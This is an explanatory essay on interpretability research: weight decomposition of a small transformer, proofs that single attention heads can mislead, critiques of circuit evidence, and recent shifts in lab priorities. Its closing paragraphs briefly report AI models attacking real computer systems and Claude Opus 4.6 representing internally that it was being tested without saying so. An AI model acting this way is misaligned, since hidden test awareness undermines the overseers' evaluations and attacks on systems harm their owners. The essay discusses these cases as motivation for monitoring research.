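Decomposing a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. When the model ran on only those pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a piece as needed. The original model had reached that level after about 8% to 12% of its training computation. The local explanations therefore leave out a good deal even before anyone combines them.

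Searching for damaging combinations gave worse results. The table shows how far the output moved from the original model's, measured as KL divergence (0 means the predictions are identical).

| Steps of the search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.3 on average. At 40.2, the predictions are unrelated to the original ones. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces are therefore essential to the model.

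This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations can be combined. The aggregation condition concerns sets of pieces that real inputs need, while a long search can exploit tiny effects of thousands of idle pieces in combinations that no one would ever use. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may even be undesirable for this reason. They don't know how much robustness is enough or whether their decomposition has reached that level. One improvement they suggest is concentrating the search on sums of pieces that other inputs need, which would be much closer to the aggregation condition.

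### The princess and the prince

A case study shows how misleading a small explanation can be. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces of the model behind this prediction in two ways. The first only required "her" to remain likely when all other pieces were removed. The second also required it to remain likely under random removals and removals chosen to do damage. The table gives the probability of "her" with each set of pieces.

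| Pieces in the explanation | All others removed | Random removal | Damaging removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", through attention in the last layer. The others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they make "her" far more likely than the full model does, because they leave out the routes that favour other words, so they are enough to produce the prediction but not to explain why the model gives it a probability of 0.586.

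After "The prince lost", the model predicts "his". The larger explanation of this prediction has 160 pieces and shares 95 of them, including those that detect the verb, with the explanation for the princess, so the two sets together contain 215. Running the model on only these 215 pieces and checking for "her" in one sentence and "his" in the other would directly test aggregation. The small explanation for the prince suggests why the test could fail. Its pieces are less specific to gender, and when the model processes the princess sentence with only those pieces, it predicts "his". The model seems to use male pronouns unless something overrides them, which studying the prince sentence alone would not reveal.

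If a piece of a model plays the same role on all inputs, changing it should also have a predictable effect on all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by editing one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have only a few pieces for them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

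Even a successful union of pieces would identify only which weights matter, and a researcher would still have to work out what they compute together. The graphs that connect the pieces are also limited, because they use gradients that hold only for the prompt on which they were measured.

### Why single components can mislead

A single component may reveal little about how a model processes the bracket languages that Jumelet and Zuidema used to test attribution methods. After "([]", the only closing bracket that can follow is ")". A program would normally keep a list of unmatched opening brackets and look up the last one, so a researcher might expect an attention head to focus on that bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer doesn't have to work this way.

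They studied two-layer models whose first layer records only the type of each bracket and how deeply it is nested. Let $u$ be what a bracket adds to the output of attention in the second layer, before normalisation. Under mild assumptions, a model that predicts optimally for sequences of every length must satisfy

$$u(\text{opening bracket}) + u(\text{matching closing bracket}) = 0$$

A completed pair of brackets doesn't affect what may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets have to cancel. If they didn't, a long enough series of completed pairs would outweigh the information about the bracket still open.

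Many attention patterns meet this condition, including one in which the head attends equally to every token. In "([]", suppose that "(" contributes the vector $a$, "[" contributes $b$ and "]" contributes $-b$. The sum is $a$, which is enough for the rest of the model to predict ")". But the attention pattern is the same for every sequence of that length, so it contains no information about the brackets.

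Trained models also varied widely. Wen and colleagues trained small models with a single attention head per layer. All the models predicted at least 97% of the closing brackets correctly, but most didn't focus on the last unmatched bracket. The average difference between the attention patterns of models with different random starting weights was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer, so the variety depends on how much freedom the model has.

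In a second theorem, Wen and colleagues showed that one can almost certainly approximate any smaller transformer by setting individual weights to zero in a sufficiently large random one. Some layers of the large network then only pass information on, and any chosen weight matrix can be in one of those layers. Two networks can therefore have an identical matrix in the same place and still compute different things.

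These results show what is possible but not what is typical of large language models, and they apply to methods that examine one component in isolation. They are a weaker objection to Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study of agreement, because it also found a neuron that responds to the head's signal and showed that changing the signal changes the verb.

The second theorem does raise a problem for circuits. If deleting weights can turn a random network into almost anything, a subset of parts that reproduces a model's output is weak evidence of how the model works. The six pieces that predicted "her" are a practical example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.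 The paper cites studies in which attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Such tests matter especially for aggregation, because adding up thousands of explanations that would fit an untrained network equally well can't produce knowledge about the trained one.

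### Whether a complete account is realistic

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single inputs into accounts of narrow topics, such as pronouns or closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Their method has progressed, since earlier versions had mostly worked on toy models. They also argue that people will need to understand networks at the level of their weights before they can design networks with the qualities they want. However, they traced only a few behaviours by hand, and the model they decomposed is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

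Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, where several of Bushnaq's team also work, is more optimistic. Many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this was mostly due to poor tools and flaws in early networks. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

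If these estimates are right, researchers could study a model's own neurons instead of training another network to untangle them. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and works for a company with an interest in the answer. Clear units also solve only part of the problem, because a connection between two clear units can still be interference, as the one from "IN" to "utions" is.

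Two of the largest research teams have moved away from seeking a complete account. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they can test on current models. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). His team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as well as descriptions of model behaviour at other levels of abstraction.

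Lindsey explains the change largely by present needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have done things such as attacking real computer systems. A team that expected to understand a model completely in ten years might still make the same choice, so the change is only weak evidence about whether a complete account is possible.

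*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool for the nearer-term work that translates hidden states into ordinary language. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

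A description of a single hidden state doesn't have to meet any condition for being combined with others into a global account. Investigators can use it to help reconstruct a single incident, but not to determine whether the same cause would lead to the same behaviour on a different prompt.
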